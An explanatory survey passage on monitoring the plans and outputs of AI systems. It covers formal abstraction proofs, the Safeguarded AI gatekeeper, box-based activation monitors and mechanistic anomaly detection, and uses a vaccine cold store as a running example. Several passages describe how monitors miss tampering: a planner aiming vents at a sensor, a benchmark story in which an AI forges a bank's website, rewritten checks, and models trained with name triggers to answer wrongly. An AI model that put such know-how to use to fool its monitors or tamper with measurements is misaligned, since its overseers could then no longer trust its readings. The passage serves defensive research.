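Henzinger, Jhala and Majumdar (2015) explain in lecture slides how to choose the split. At the point where the real system can no longer follow the path, a cell contains some states that the system can reach and others from which the path could continue, but no state in both groups. The program adds a feature that separates the two groups.

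Suppose the plan in the cold store is to keep the fan on for the next hour, but the abstraction records only the vaccine's temperature. The check fails, with a counterexample in which the air is at 25 °C and the vaccine reaches 9 °C. In the detailed model, the air can't be that warm while the fan is running, so the counterexample is spurious. The fan is on in the states that the plan can reach and off in those that lead to 9 °C, so the program adds the fan's state to the abstraction and checks again. This time it gets a range of 4.9 to 5.1 °C for the vaccine, which is a pass.

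If the plan is to switch the fan off, the detailed model allows the same path, so the counterexample is real. The builders can then forbid the plan, or have the program add the air temperature and allow the plan when the air is at most 20 °C.

This procedure adds only the detail that a proof needs. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues kept the number of cells small in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000) by letting the level of detail differ from one variable to the next. For the conference version, they tested the method on a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches. Each latch stores one bit, so together they have about 10¹⁵⁰ possible combinations of values.

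If the detailed model has a finite number of states, the loop must end, because every round splits at least one cell and the program eventually runs out of cells to split. With an infinite number of states, the loop may run forever. In either case, the program tests each counterexample against the detailed model, so it will never suggest a feature that the detailed model leaves out. It could find the fan, but it could not find the vents if the builders had forgotten to include them in that model.

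### Lower and upper probabilities

So far, one possible bad outcome has prevented a "pass", however unlikely. Fans sometimes break, so a monitor whose model includes breakdowns could never pass anything. The builders may prefer to require only a high enough probability that the vaccine stays in range.

Merging states makes such probabilities uncertain. Suppose a new fan has a 0.1% chance of breaking down in any hour, an old fan has a 1% chance, and a breakdown always spoils the vaccine. If the abstraction doesn't record the fan's age, the monitor can only bound the hourly risk between 0.1% and 1%. The probability that the vaccine survives 24 hours is then between 0.99²⁴ and 0.999²⁴, or about 79% and 98%.

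If the builders require 95%, the monitor returns "pass" when the lower probability is at least 95%, "fail" when the upper probability is below 95%, and "unknown" otherwise. Here the verdict is "unknown". Recording the fan's age gives a definite verdict, since a store with a new fan passes at 98% and a store with an old fan fails at 79%.

An *uncertain Markov decision process* is the general form of this model. For each cell s and action a, it has a set Γ(s, a) of possible probability distributions over the next cell. In an *interval* Markov decision process, each possible next cell has a lowest and a highest probability, as the breakdown does here. The program calculates the lower probability of staying safe by working backwards from the end of the period. Let Vₖ(s) be the lower probability of staying safe for k more steps from cell s. V₀ is 1 in acceptable cells, and every Vₖ is 0 in unacceptable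 ones. For acceptable cells,

Vₖ₊₁(s) = maxₐ min_{P ∈ Γ(s, a)} Σ P(s′) · Vₖ(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next cells s′. The planner picks the best action, and an imaginary opponent then picks the worst distribution in the set. The upper probability comes from the same formula with the opponent picking the best distribution. To check a fixed plan, the program leaves out the choice of action.

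### When finer cells close the gap

Recording the fan's age closed the gap completely, but splitting cells doesn't always help. In *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions*, Gracia and Lahijanian (2026) worked out when it does. They give the example of a self-driving car whose probability of staying safe is known only to be between 90% and 100%, a range too wide to justify putting it on the road.

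Two methods can turn a detailed model with random disturbances into one with uncertain transition probabilities. Both divide the possible disturbances into pieces with known probabilities and calculate, for each piece, the region where a cell could land. The *interval* method then treats each destination cell separately. The cell's lower probability is the total for pieces whose regions lie entirely inside it, and its upper probability is the total for pieces whose regions overlap it. The *set-valued* method groups the cells that a piece can reach. The group gets the piece's full probability, and only the division within the group is uncertain.

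In an invented example, a disturbance has two equally likely values. One sends the current cell to a region lying across two good cells, and the other to a region lying across two bad cells. With the interval method, each of the four cells has a lower probability of 0, because no region fits inside a single cell, and an upper probability of 0.5. These ranges allow 0.5 for each good cell and 0 for each bad one, or the reverse, so the bounds on the probability of a good outcome are 0 and 1. The set-valued method gives the good pair and the bad pair exactly 0.5 each, so both bounds are 0.5.

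Smaller cells won't help the interval method if the landing regions still cross cell boundaries. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that this can happen however small the cells become. Their counterexample has one action, one step and a grid of equal cells. The system must not be contractive, which means that under some disturbance the step makes some set of states wider. They choose the disturbance so that half the time it sends the whole cell into the target region. On every grid beyond a certain fineness, the interval method gives bounds of 0 and 1, so a program that keeps refining the grid until the gap falls below 0.9, the tolerance they picked for the proof, will run forever.

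The result applies to one way of calculating the intervals. Other ways close the gap for restricted kinds of system, such as linear systems or those with additive Gaussian noise. Gracia and Lahijanian expect the same failure on uneven grids but have not proved it. The proof also does not cover the cold store's formula, which shrinks any difference in the vaccine's starting temperature to 80% of its size. Even a shrunken region can still lie across a boundary, however.

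For the set-valued method, they prove that the gap always closes. They measure the uncertainty in a set of distributions by the average distance one would have to move probability to turn one distribution in the set into another. If the widest cell has width 2η, and the disturbance pieces are no wider than that, this distance is at most

(4L + 2)η,

where L is the most that a single step can magnify a difference in the state or the disturbance. In the cold store, with the air temperature as the disturbance, L is 0.8. Cells 0.1 °C wide then leave an uncertainty of at most 0.26 °C per step, and halving the cells halves it. As the uncertainty shrinks to zero, both bounds approach the highest probability that any controller could achieve. Refinement therefore reaches any chosen tolerance in finite time, provided the task has a time limit.

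Gracia and Lahijanian also tested both methods on a heating problem. The controller had 20 steps to bring a temperature to between 20.75 and 21.25 °C without leaving the range from 19 to 22 °C. After eight rounds of refinement, the set-valued method had reduced the gap to less than two percentage points, while the interval method had not improved. The final grid had 1,280 cells for a single temperature. At the same resolution, a store with three separate temperatures would need about two billion cells. Their theory also assumes a fully known model, including the probabilities of the disturbances.

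### Proofs about the plans of AI systems

David Dalrymple's thesis for a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA, proposed using such bounds to control advanced AI (Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*). Developers mostly judge AI systems by testing them, either with a fixed set of questions or by having skilled users try to provoke bad behaviour. Dalrymple argues that finding a problem this way is informative, but finding none is weak evidence of safety because the tests cover few of the situations a system will meet. He would prefer a guarantee that, for every starting condition in an infinite family, the probability of an unsafe course of events is below a stated limit.

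A "gatekeeper" would provide this guarantee in three stages. First, AI systems help human experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, along with a specification of what counts as safe. Second, AI systems search for a proof that the controller meets the specification in that model, and write it as a certificate that a simple, formally verified program can check. Third, developers adapt a powerful AI model into a controller that is easier to verify. In the cold store, the planner could run a plan only if a certificate showed, for example, that the chance of spoiling the vaccine was below 1%.

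One advantage of certificates is that nobody has to trust the AI that finds the proof. A proof can be checked mechanically even though finding it may take great ingenuity. A faulty or deceptive AI might fail to produce a valid certificate, but it couldn't make a correct checker accept an invalid one.

In 2024, Dalrymple and other researchers proposed a more general approach called *guaranteed safe AI*. It has the same main parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that connects the two. The ARIA programme aimed to demonstrate the idea in at least one narrow area, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing a supply chain, where full use might be worth billions of pounds.

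Besides sound bounds, the second version of the thesis accepts estimates that are guaranteed to become correct only in the limit, if their developers use adversarial training. A system that relies on such an estimate could give a silent pass even with a perfect world model, because any actual calculation stops before the limit.

### The model and the world

The main objection to all these methods is that a proof covers the model and not the world. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, illustrate this with self-driving cars. Engineers can build and thoroughly verify a guard that checks each proposed action. But the guard works by simulating the action in a model of the car's surroundings. Machine learning builds that model from camera images and other sensor data, and nobody can assure that it is accurate.

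The vents in the cold store show how a valid proof can lead to a silent pass. Suppose the builders leave the vents out of their model, in which the air around the vaccine is between 4.5 and 5.5 °C whenever the fan is on and the sensor reads 5 °C. The planner turns the vents towards the sensor, which leaves the air around the vaccine at 20 °C. The monitor proves from the model that the vaccine will be between 4.9 and 5.1 °C in an hour. In fact it will be at 8 °C, and an hour later at 10.4 °C.

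Better proofs do little to reduce the overall risk of harm when the model may be incomplete. Suppose a proof shows that the chance of harm is at most 0.1% if the model is right, and there is a 5% chance that the model has left out something important. The overall chance of harm could then be as high as 5.1%. Tightening the proof's bound a hundredfold, to 0.001%, would only lower this to 5.001%. Even the 5% may be too low if a planner is searching for cheap, provable plans, because some bad plans meet both criteria when the model leaves out a vent.

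Dalrymple replies that people can inspect the model. His thesis requires teams of humans to audit it, and therefore a modelling language that humans can understand. This partly answers Bloomfield and Rushby, whose objection is about models that a neural network builds from sensor data as it runs. People can criticise a written model of a cold store in a way they can't criticise the network's internal picture of a road, and an engineer who reads it might ask about the vents. But the monitor still depends on its sensors to work out which state the store is in now.

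A sound proof doesn't need an accurate model, only one that includes everything that might happen. The builders don't have to predict the air temperature if they can show that it never exceeds 25 °C. They can be wrong about the details and still never give a silent pass. Wider ranges prove less, however, so more verdicts come back "unknown". Proponents of formal guarantees accept this because, if the search finds no strong enough bound, the AI system doesn't get permission to act, which is a commercial failure but not a catastrophe. Over-approximation protects against a model that is too vague, but not against one that omits something, because the proof can then succeed even if the system is unsafe.

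Measurements can reveal some of a model's omissions. If the model allows only 4.9 to 5.1 °C and a thermometer in a vial of vaccine reads 8 °C, the model is wrong, and the monitor should stop relying on it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a similar design for cars, in which the system constantly predicts its sensor readings and treats a large prediction error as a reason to reassess. This method can detect only model errors that affect a sensor reading, so with a single sensor it would miss the turned vents.

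Bloomfield and Rushby's more immediate suggestion is to keep the guard's model simple enough to verify. Automatic emergency braking needs little more than a radar and the physics of a moving car, and engineers can give strong assurance for it in narrow conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. But a guard with such a simple model may brake hard for an empty cardboard box and cause a rear-end collision. They would therefore add a second, learned system that detects the box earlier and changes lanes. Nobody could prove that the second system is safe, but it wouldn't need a proof, because it is there to reduce how often the emergency brake has to act.

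## Learning from data where the known region ends

A proof needs a detailed model, and builders often don't have one. Nobody can write down a formula for all the camera images that show a pedestrian, and the builders of the cold store did not know that the vents mattered. But builders usually have a record of past cases. A monitor can learn from this record which states are familiar, then return "pass" only for those and "unknown" for everything else. It is hard to decide how far the familiar region extends, because a new case is almost never identical to an old one.

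### Rules that are simple and narrow

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* suggests looking for a rule that is simple and also admits as little as possible. In its example, someone has a category of numbers in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it, while 4, 14 and 28 do not. At least four rules fit all seven answers:

| Rule | How many numbers it admits |
|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Infinitely many |
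| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 |

A program that looks for the simplest rule will choose "all odd numbers". It will then accept −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹, which have little in common with the examples except being odd. The last rule is the narrowest, but it only lists the examples, so it can never accept anything new. A conservative boundary lies somewhere between these two. Arbital doesn't say how much simplicity a program should give up to make a rule narrower.

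In the article's other example, an AI sees five burritos and five other things, then has to make a burrito that is safe to eat. The simplest rule that separates the two groups need not mention poison. The builders could add a burrito containing botulinum toxin as a bad example, but the AI might still use ricin, and if they added one containing ricin, it might still use radioactive iodine. A narrow rule, which stays close to the five good burritos in every respect, should exclude even poisons that nobody thought of, because none of the five was poisonous. But it must still allow a sixth burrito that differs from the first five in some of its molecules.

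A narrow rule about photographs of burritos would not be enough, because a safe burrito and a poisoned one can look the same. Arbital therefore recommends drawing the boundary around the things that cause the images. A narrow rule about the sensor reading in the cold store has the same problem. But a program has access to the causes only through its model of the world, so this advice works only if the model represents the difference between causes that produce the same image or reading.

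One reader of the article asked whether this amounts to a classifier that tries hard to avoid false positives, which are cases it wrongly accepts. A formula proposed in another comment penalises false positives a hundred times as heavily as false negatives and adds a smaller penalty for complexity. The number example shows why such a formula may not help. All four rules classify the seven examples correctly, so none incurs a penalty for false positives, and the complexity penalty then favours "all odd numbers". According to a reply on the page, the examples may also be ambiguous in ways the builders don't know about, so the program has to stay close to the accepted cases even where no example requires it.

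Christiano (2016), an AI alignment researcher, questioned whether builders need to work on conservatism at all. In a comment on the burrito example, he thought it was hopeless for builders to rely only on examples and hope that the AI would extend the concept as they intended. But if they had a procedure that could determine, given enough time, whether something is a burrito, they could reward the AI according to the procedure's results. An AI that can learn the concept "definitely a burrito" would then earn a high reward by making only definite burritos, so it would become cautious without any special effort by the builders.

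Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, asked in reply whether this assumed a rating machine that the AI could not tamper with and that could detect poisons unknown to its makers. Christiano answered that the judge probably needs to be only modestly more powerful than the AI that makes the burritos. If it checks 1% of them, it can use 50 times the resources on each check that the AI used on each burrito, and total resource use will rise by only half. He said the biggest open problem for his approach was finding a strategy by which the judge could win.

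The vaccine store has a procedure of this kind, because a laboratory can test a vial. These tests could be used to train a planner to be careful if they covered a sample of its own plans. But they can't replace the monitor, which has to produce its result from the readings alone, before the vaccine spoils.

### Boxes around familiar cases

A similar problem arises with neural networks that classify images, because they assign every image to one of the classes they have learned, even if it shows something else. Such a network passes an image through several layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron produces a number, its *activation*, and the last layer determines the class.

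Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, describe a monitor that can answer "do not know" instead. It watches a layer near the output, on the assumption that activations there are similar for images of the same class and different for images of different classes. A program builds the monitor in three steps:

1. Run the trained network on labelled examples. For each class, collect the layer's activations for every example that the network classifies correctly.
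2. Divide the activations for each class into clusters of nearby points. The program keeps adding clusters until another one would bring little improvement.
3. For each cluster, store the lowest and highest value of every neuron. These ranges form a box.

For each new image, the monitor accepts the prediction if the activations lie inside one of the boxes for the predicted class, and otherwise gives a warning.

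In an example with two neurons, the training images of one class have activations from 0 to 0.04 in the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 in the second. For the other class, the ranges are 0.3 to 0.52 and 0.45 to 0.51. Each pair of ranges defines a box. If a new image produces 0.02 and 0.3, the monitor accepts it when the network predicts the first class but warns when the network predicts the second, because the point is outside the second class's box. An image that produces 0.1 and 0.3 is outside both boxes, so the monitor warns whichever class the network predicts.

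A box needs two numbers per neuron, however many examples it covers, and checking a new image takes only a few comparisons per neuron. The monitor in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) instead stores the patterns of on and off neurons for each class, along with patterns that differ from these in only a few neurons. When Henzinger and colleagues tried this method on a layer of 84 neurons, it used up all 8 GB of their computer's memory.

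The same procedure works with ordinary readings. Suppose the builders of the cold store add a meter for the compressor's power. In the logs, the power is between 0.8 and 1.5 kW and the sensor reads between 3 and 7 °C, so these two ranges form a box. When the planner turns the vents towards the sensor, the compressor has only a few litres of air to cool, and its power falls to 0.3 kW. The sensor still reads 5 °C, but the monitor returns "unknown" because 0.3 kW is outside the box. To get this result from a proof, the builders would have had to know about the vents, but here they only needed a reading that the vents happened to affect.

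Suppose a worker leaves the door open. The compressor runs at 1.2 kW and keeps the air around the sensor at 5 °C, while the vaccine near the door warms to 12 °C. The power and sensor temperature readings are both well inside the box, so the monitor returns "pass".

### What the boxes guarantee

Henzinger and colleagues prove that the monitor always accepts the examples used to build it. They also prove that every warning is genuine once the boxes have *converged*, meaning that no further example of a known class would enlarge them. But builders can't confirm convergence from a limited set of examples, because the next hot day may bring a higher power reading than any in the logs.

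Both results concern warnings and don't show whether an accepted input is safe. As the researchers acknowledge, a point outside a box certainly differs from everything the box was meant to cover, but a point inside may belong to the class or may be something new. They suggest running a different kind of detector alongside the monitor to look for new inputs that land inside a box.

More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, because each new example either leaves a box unchanged or enlarges it. Larger boxes cause fewer false alarms but can admit more bad states. If the builders log another year of good operation and the power once reaches 1.7 kW, the monitor will then also accept an open door at 1.6 kW.

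Boxes provide no soundness guarantee in a box monitor, although they support sound proofs in abstract interpretation, where they come from. In a proof, the box covers everything that might happen, so extra states can only cause false alarms. A box monitor's box covers the good examples, and the monitor treats any extra states inside it as good too, so it can accept bad states without raising an alarm.

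### Empty space inside a box

The extra states matter most when a box is mostly empty. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, introduced a measure of this emptiness called *clustering coverage*. They divide each side of the box around all n examples into n equal parts, which cuts the box into tiles. Clustering coverage is the fraction of those tiles that the smaller boxes touch after clustering.

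Their example has five points in two clusters. A single box around all five runs from 0.1 to 1.0 in one direction and from 0.2 to 1.0 in the other. Five parts on each side make 25 tiles. The table shows the points in each cluster, the ranges of the smaller box around them and the number of tiles it touches:

| Points in the cluster | First value | Second value | Tiles touched |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 1.0) and (0.1, 0.5) | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.5 to 1.0 | 1 × 4 = 4 |
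| (1.0, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2) | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 3 × 1 = 3 |

The coverage is therefore (4 + 3)/25 = 0.28. A new point at (0.6, 0.8) is inside the single box but outside both of the smaller ones, and it isn't close to any of the examples. The measure is rough because it counts a whole tile even if a box only touches its edge. The two small boxes actually take up 12.5% of the large one's area.

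Coverage can be too low. If every point had its own cluster, each box would shrink to a single point and the monitor would reject everything new, like the rule "only 3, 5, 13 and 19". Wu and colleagues describe very small clusters as a form of overfitting, which means fitting the examples so closely that the result no longer applies to new cases. They use coverage to find the range of settings where clustering makes a real difference, then choose a setting within that range for each class, based on how well the monitor performs.

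Clustering helps because it preserves relationships between readings. Suppose the builders of the cold store also record the outside temperature. The compressor uses 0.8 to 1.0 kW on cool nights, at 10 to 18 °C, and 1.2 to 1.5 kW on hot days, at 25 to 35 °C. A single box would pass 1.2 kW at any outside temperature from 10 to 35 °C. With one box for nights and another for days, the monitor returns "unknown" if the door is open on a 16 °C night and the compressor is using 1.2 kW. On a hot day, 1.2 kW is normal, so the monitor still passes that reading when the door is open.

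Another way to keep such relationships is to use a more complicated shape. Henzinger and colleagues tried octagons, which also limit how each pair of neurons can vary together. On images of handwritten digits, boxes on four layers detected more unfamiliar images than octagons on one layer, with fewer false alarms. The boxes took 2 seconds and the octagons took 121.

### Learning from known mistakes

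The original box monitor learns only from correct classifications. Wu and colleagues also build boxes from the examples that the network wrongly assigned to each class. A new input can then fall into four kinds of region, for which they use three verdicts:

| Inside a box of correct cases | Inside a box of mistakes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Accept |
| Yes | Yes | Uncertainty |
| No | Yes | Reject |
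| No | No | Reject |

A small network with two neurons in the monitored layer illustrates this. Four correctly classified examples form two clusters, one near (0.15, 0.11) and the other near (0.74, 0.66). Two mistakes lie between them, near (0.34, 0.33). A single box around all the correct examples would contain the whole box around the mistakes. The original monitor would accept any input in that overlap, whereas the new one would output "uncertainty". Giving each cluster its own box removes the overlap, and the monitor then rejects inputs that resemble the mistakes.

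If a monitor often outputs "uncertainty", its boxes may be too large, in which case more clusters will help. Alternatively, the network may produce nearly the same activations for good and bad inputs. If so, no arrangement of boxes can separate them properly, and the builders need a different layer or a better network, just as the builders of the cold store may need another sensor.

"Uncertainty" requires evidence both for and against accepting a state, while "unknown" also covers states with no evidence at all. Wu and colleagues reject states with no evidence, along with those that resemble only past mistakes. A state marked uncertain or rejected will not pass silently, but someone investigating the alarm would want to know whether the state resembles an earlier failure or nothing on record.

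Suppose the cold store's logs include several incidents with an open door, during which the compressor used between 1.1 and 1.3 kW and the sensor read between 4 and 6 °C. These readings form a box of mistakes inside the box of good operation. The monitor now outputs "uncertainty" instead of "pass" for an open door at 1.2 kW and 5 °C. It also does so for every normal hour with similar readings, because it records nothing that distinguishes the two. If nobody has logged a particular kind of failure, the monitor has no box of mistakes for it.

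### Reducing false alarms

Later researchers mostly tried to make box monitors raise fewer false alarms or to replace the yes-or-no answer with a score, though each change has a drawback.

In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng (2020) tested monitors on a laboratory track with a neural network that steered by camera. Slight changes in the light set off false alarms. He therefore replaced each training example with a range of activations that covers every change to the input up to a chosen limit Δ. The calculation uses the same rules for ranges as a proof by abstract interpretation. Suppose a neuron computes 2x₁ − x₂, and both inputs are 0.5 in a training example. The activation is 0.5, but if each input can change by up to 0.1, the activation can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, and the box must include this whole range.

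This guarantees, for new inputs as well as old ones, that if the monitor warns, no training example is within Δ of the input. In the best configuration, the false alarm rate fell from 0.62% to 0.125%, and the monitor still detected about as many unusual conditions, such as darkness or ice on the track. But the guarantee again covers only warnings, and the boxes are larger than before. Cheng reports that some monitors had no false alarms but hardly ever warned.

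One outlier can stretch a box permanently. If a faulty meter once recorded 0.2 kW in the cold store during good operation, a single box would run from 0.2 to 1.5 kW, and the monitor would no longer detect the turned vents. A *Gaussian monitor* avoids this by fitting a normal distribution to each neuron's activations and keeping only the range that contains about 95% of them. With an average power of 1.15 kW and a standard deviation of 0.15 kW, the range would be about 0.85 to 1.45 kW, and one faulty reading among thousands would barely change it. However, this monitor has only one box per class, so it doesn't capture the relationships that clusters preserve.

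Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, combined the two methods by dividing the examples into clusters and then fitting the 95% ranges within each cluster. The resulting monitor is no longer guaranteed to accept all its own training examples. If 40 neurons were independent, all of them would be in range for only 13% (0.95⁴⁰) of familiar inputs. The monitor therefore gives an alarm only if too few neurons are in range. The researchers set the threshold so that 10% of correctly classified familiar images caused a false alarm. This rule can also miss a single extreme value. A monitor for the cold store that required nine of its ten readings to be in range would give no alarm for the turned vents if only the compressor's power was unusual.

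Clustering clearly improved the Gaussian monitor on a varied set of photographs, and made less difference on traffic signs. In these tests, Hashemi and colleagues wanted alarms only for inputs the network got wrong, not for unfamiliar ones it still classified correctly. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with landing by camera, also uses a box monitor to detect inputs the network can't handle. It adds one monitor to check that the input meets the stated operating conditions and another to check for unusual image properties.

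**Asking a person**

*Into the Unknown* (Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger, 2020) replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance. For each neuron, the monitor divides the difference between the new activation and the cluster's centre by half the width of the box. The largest result is the distance to that cluster, and the monitor uses the nearest cluster for the predicted class. The threshold starts at 1, which is roughly the edge of the box.

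If the distance is above the threshold, the monitor prompts a person for the correct label. The system can then learn a new class or adjust the threshold, so it doesn't keep repeating the same false alarm. But someone has to be available to answer, and a higher threshold makes the accepted region larger. *Into the unknown* (Kueffner, Lukina and colleagues, 2023), an extended version of this work, also uses the distance to retrain the network, so that the monitor can detect new classes more easily without making the network less accurate.

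*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) extends the box monitor to many layers at once and counts how many limits an input breaks. Image networks often apply the same filter at every position, which produces far too many activations to monitor individually. For each filter, the method records only the lowest response, the highest response and the fraction of positions where the filter is active. It also uses the activations of the layer just before the output.

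Clustering works poorly with so many values, so the method forms the clusters from the active fractions alone and then builds boxes from all the values. It merges clusters based on the distance between their two farthest members, which keeps them compact. By default, a class with n examples gets about √n clusters, so a class with 10,000 examples has about 100 boxes.

Let φᵢ(x) be the i-th monitored value for input x, and let box c allow values from L_c,i to U_c,i. The *exceedance count* for class k is

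S(x, k) = min_c Σᵢ 1[φᵢ(x) < L_c,i or φᵢ(x) > U_c,i],

where the minimum runs over all boxes for class k, and the expression 1[…] is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. In other words, the score is the number of limits that the input breaks in the box that suits it best. The *exceedance distance* instead adds up how far each value is outside its range. With either score, the monitor gives an alarm above a chosen threshold.

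The network may also give substantial probability to more than one class, so the method can average the scores over all classes, weighted by those probabilities. If the network gives 60% to a class with a score of 0 and 40% to a class with a score of 10, the average is 4, whereas the score for the predicted class alone would be 0. In tests, averaging helped most when there were many classes. However, if the network gives a wrong class a probability near 100%, the scores for the other classes will have almost no weight.

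The choice of score affects which states look most unusual. This table applies three scores to the cold store, with a single box from 0.8 to 1.5 kW and from 3 to 7 °C, and with the centre of the cluster in the middle of the box:

| State | Power | Sensor | Exceedance count | Exceedance distance | Distance used by Lukina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vents aimed at the sensor | 0.3 kW | 5 °C | 1 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
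| Slightly warm store | 1.2 kW | 7.5 °C | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Slightly warm store, low power | 0.7 kW | 7.1 °C | 2 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Door open | 1.2 kW | 5 °C | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The exceedance count ranks the third state as the most unusual, although both its readings are only just outside the box. The exceedance distance treats half a kilowatt and half a degree as equal, so it can't separate the first two states. Yahiaoui and colleagues reduce this problem by rescaling most of the values before they build the boxes. The distance used by Lukina and colleagues accounts for the width of each range and ranks the turned vents clearly first.

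The open door gets an ordinary value on all three scores, and no threshold can separate it from an hour of good operation with the same readings. The builders would have to give the monitor another input, such as a switch on the door.

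## Checking whether a good result came about for the usual reason

A box monitor checks whether readings look familiar. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* instead checks whether a good reading came about in the usual way. In the cold store, the sensor normally reads 5 °C because the compressor has cooled the whole room. When the planner aims the vents at the sensor, it still reads 5 °C, but for a different reason.

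A monitor can look for the reason only indirectly, by examining a *predictor*, a machine-learning model that forecasts what the sensors will show if the planner carries out a given plan. A predictor that reliably forecasts 5 °C for plans with turned vents must take the vents into account, and this should leave traces in its internal calculations. These traces will be absent if the predictor doesn't represent the vents at all.

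### The diamond in the vault

The standard example comes from *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a model knows. Several cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour. When the model predicts that the diamond will appear to stay in place, ARC wants to know whether the diamond will really stay or whether someone will fool the cameras.

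Normally, the image of the diamond stays the same because the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the image still doesn't change, but now because the robber built a fake that reflects light in the same way. The usual explanation fails even if the fake matches the diamond atom by atom. The atoms normally stay in place because only small disturbances act on them, whereas here a huge disturbance happened to leave the same arrangement behind.

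The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect a trusted set of situations in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does.
2. Find an explanation of why the model predicts this appearance on the trusted set.
3. Take a new situation in which the model also predicts that the diamond will appear to stay.
4. Check whether the explanation accounts for the new prediction. If it doesn't, treat the case as suspect.

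The explanation has to describe how the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, turn inputs into predictions. Saying that training made the model match reality isn't enough, because that is also true when the model correctly predicts a theft. But ARC doesn't yet have an adequate definition of "explanation". It doesn't expect to prove why a complex model behaves as it does, so it is looking for a weaker, more heuristic kind of argument. The experiments so far have therefore used statistical comparisons in place of the second and fourth steps.

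### When there are several usual reasons

A good result can have many ordinary causes, and a few cases of tampering may have slipped into the trusted set. ARC's proposal allows for both. Let pₖ be the share of good results in the trusted set that reason k explains, with the shares adding up to 1. The builders don't know which reasons are bad, but they believe that the bad ones explain at most a share ε in total. A set S of reasons is *plausibly good* if its shares add up to at least 1 − ε. For a new result, the monitor calculates

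min_S (the fraction of the result that the reasons in S explain),

where the minimum runs over all plausibly good sets. It returns "pass" only if this fraction is high.

Suppose ε is 1% in the cold store, and a single reason fully explains each new reading of 5 °C:

| Reason for the reading | Share of the trusted set | Can a plausibly good set leave it out? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The compressor cools the room | 90% | No | Pass |
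| Cold outside air cools the room | 9.5% | No | Pass |
| A worker brings in ice packs | 0.5% | Yes | Unknown |
| The vents cool only the sensor | 0% | Yes | Unknown |

The ice packs cause a false alarm because they are too rare for the monitor to rule out tampering. If there were a billion equally common reasons and ε were one in a billion, any single reason could be the bad one, and the monitor would never pass anything. ARC considers these false alarms manageable because the builders can make ε smaller by cleaning the trusted set. But if they set ε too low, they risk a silent pass. If the vents had caused 2% of the trusted readings, no plausibly good set could leave them out, and the monitor would pass them.

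### New inputs and new reasons

An unusual reason is different from an unusual input. On the hottest day on record, the compressor might use more power than ever, and a box monitor would return "unknown". But the compressor would still be cooling the room in the ordinary way, so a monitor that checks reasons could return "pass". A model can also handle an ordinary-looking input in an unusual way.

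In one of ARC's examples, a language model writes a story in which a character answers a factual question wrongly. The model may lack the correct answer, or it may have predicted that this character wouldn't know it. The text could be identical in both cases, so telling them apart would require examining the model's internal calculations.

### Experiments with tampered measurements

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built four datasets to test detection methods. Each example is a text with several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. In the trusted examples, the measurements are always right. In some of the other examples, all the measurements are positive. These are called *real positives* if the outcome occurred and *fake positives* if it didn't.

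One dataset represents the vault as short Python programs. In each program, a "protector" and a "robber" run commands on a list that initially contains a diamond. Three measurements then check how shiny and how hard the contents are, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the list. In one fake positive, the robber takes the diamond, but the protector has already added an equally hard rock and rewritten the other two checks so that they always pass. The training data has 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 others, of which 40% are real positives and 10% are fake ones.

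The researchers first trained language models to predict the measurements, then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They trained the most successful type of probe on examples in which the measurements contradicted one another, on the theory that these were failed attempts at tampering. They then used it to look for similar signs in examples where all the measurements agreed.

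| Dataset | A fake positive | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The diamond is gone, but the program has rewritten the checks | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | An AI with a profit target plans to forge its bank's website | Probing for contradictions worked best, but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | A text has the properties that a certain condition should trigger, but the condition isn't met | Probing for contradictions beat the baselines, but not by enough to match a probe trained on the true answers |
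| Function correctness | A function to add two numbers returns twice the first one, and passes the tests 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 | No technique clearly beat the baselines |

Roger and colleagues give conflicting accounts of the diamond results. They write in one place that no technique came close to a probe trained on the true answers, and in another that four did.

The failure on the last dataset may be due more to the predictor than to the techniques. The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random pair of cases correctly, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The predictor scored 0.97 on individual measurements in the diamond data, but only 0.77 on the functions. A model that can't reliably predict whether a function will pass its tests may not have determined whether the function is correct either. The examples were also fixed in advance, so no program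 was searching for ways to evade the detectors.

### Language models with two ways of answering

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name like Alice and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name like Bob. They used 16 names of each type.

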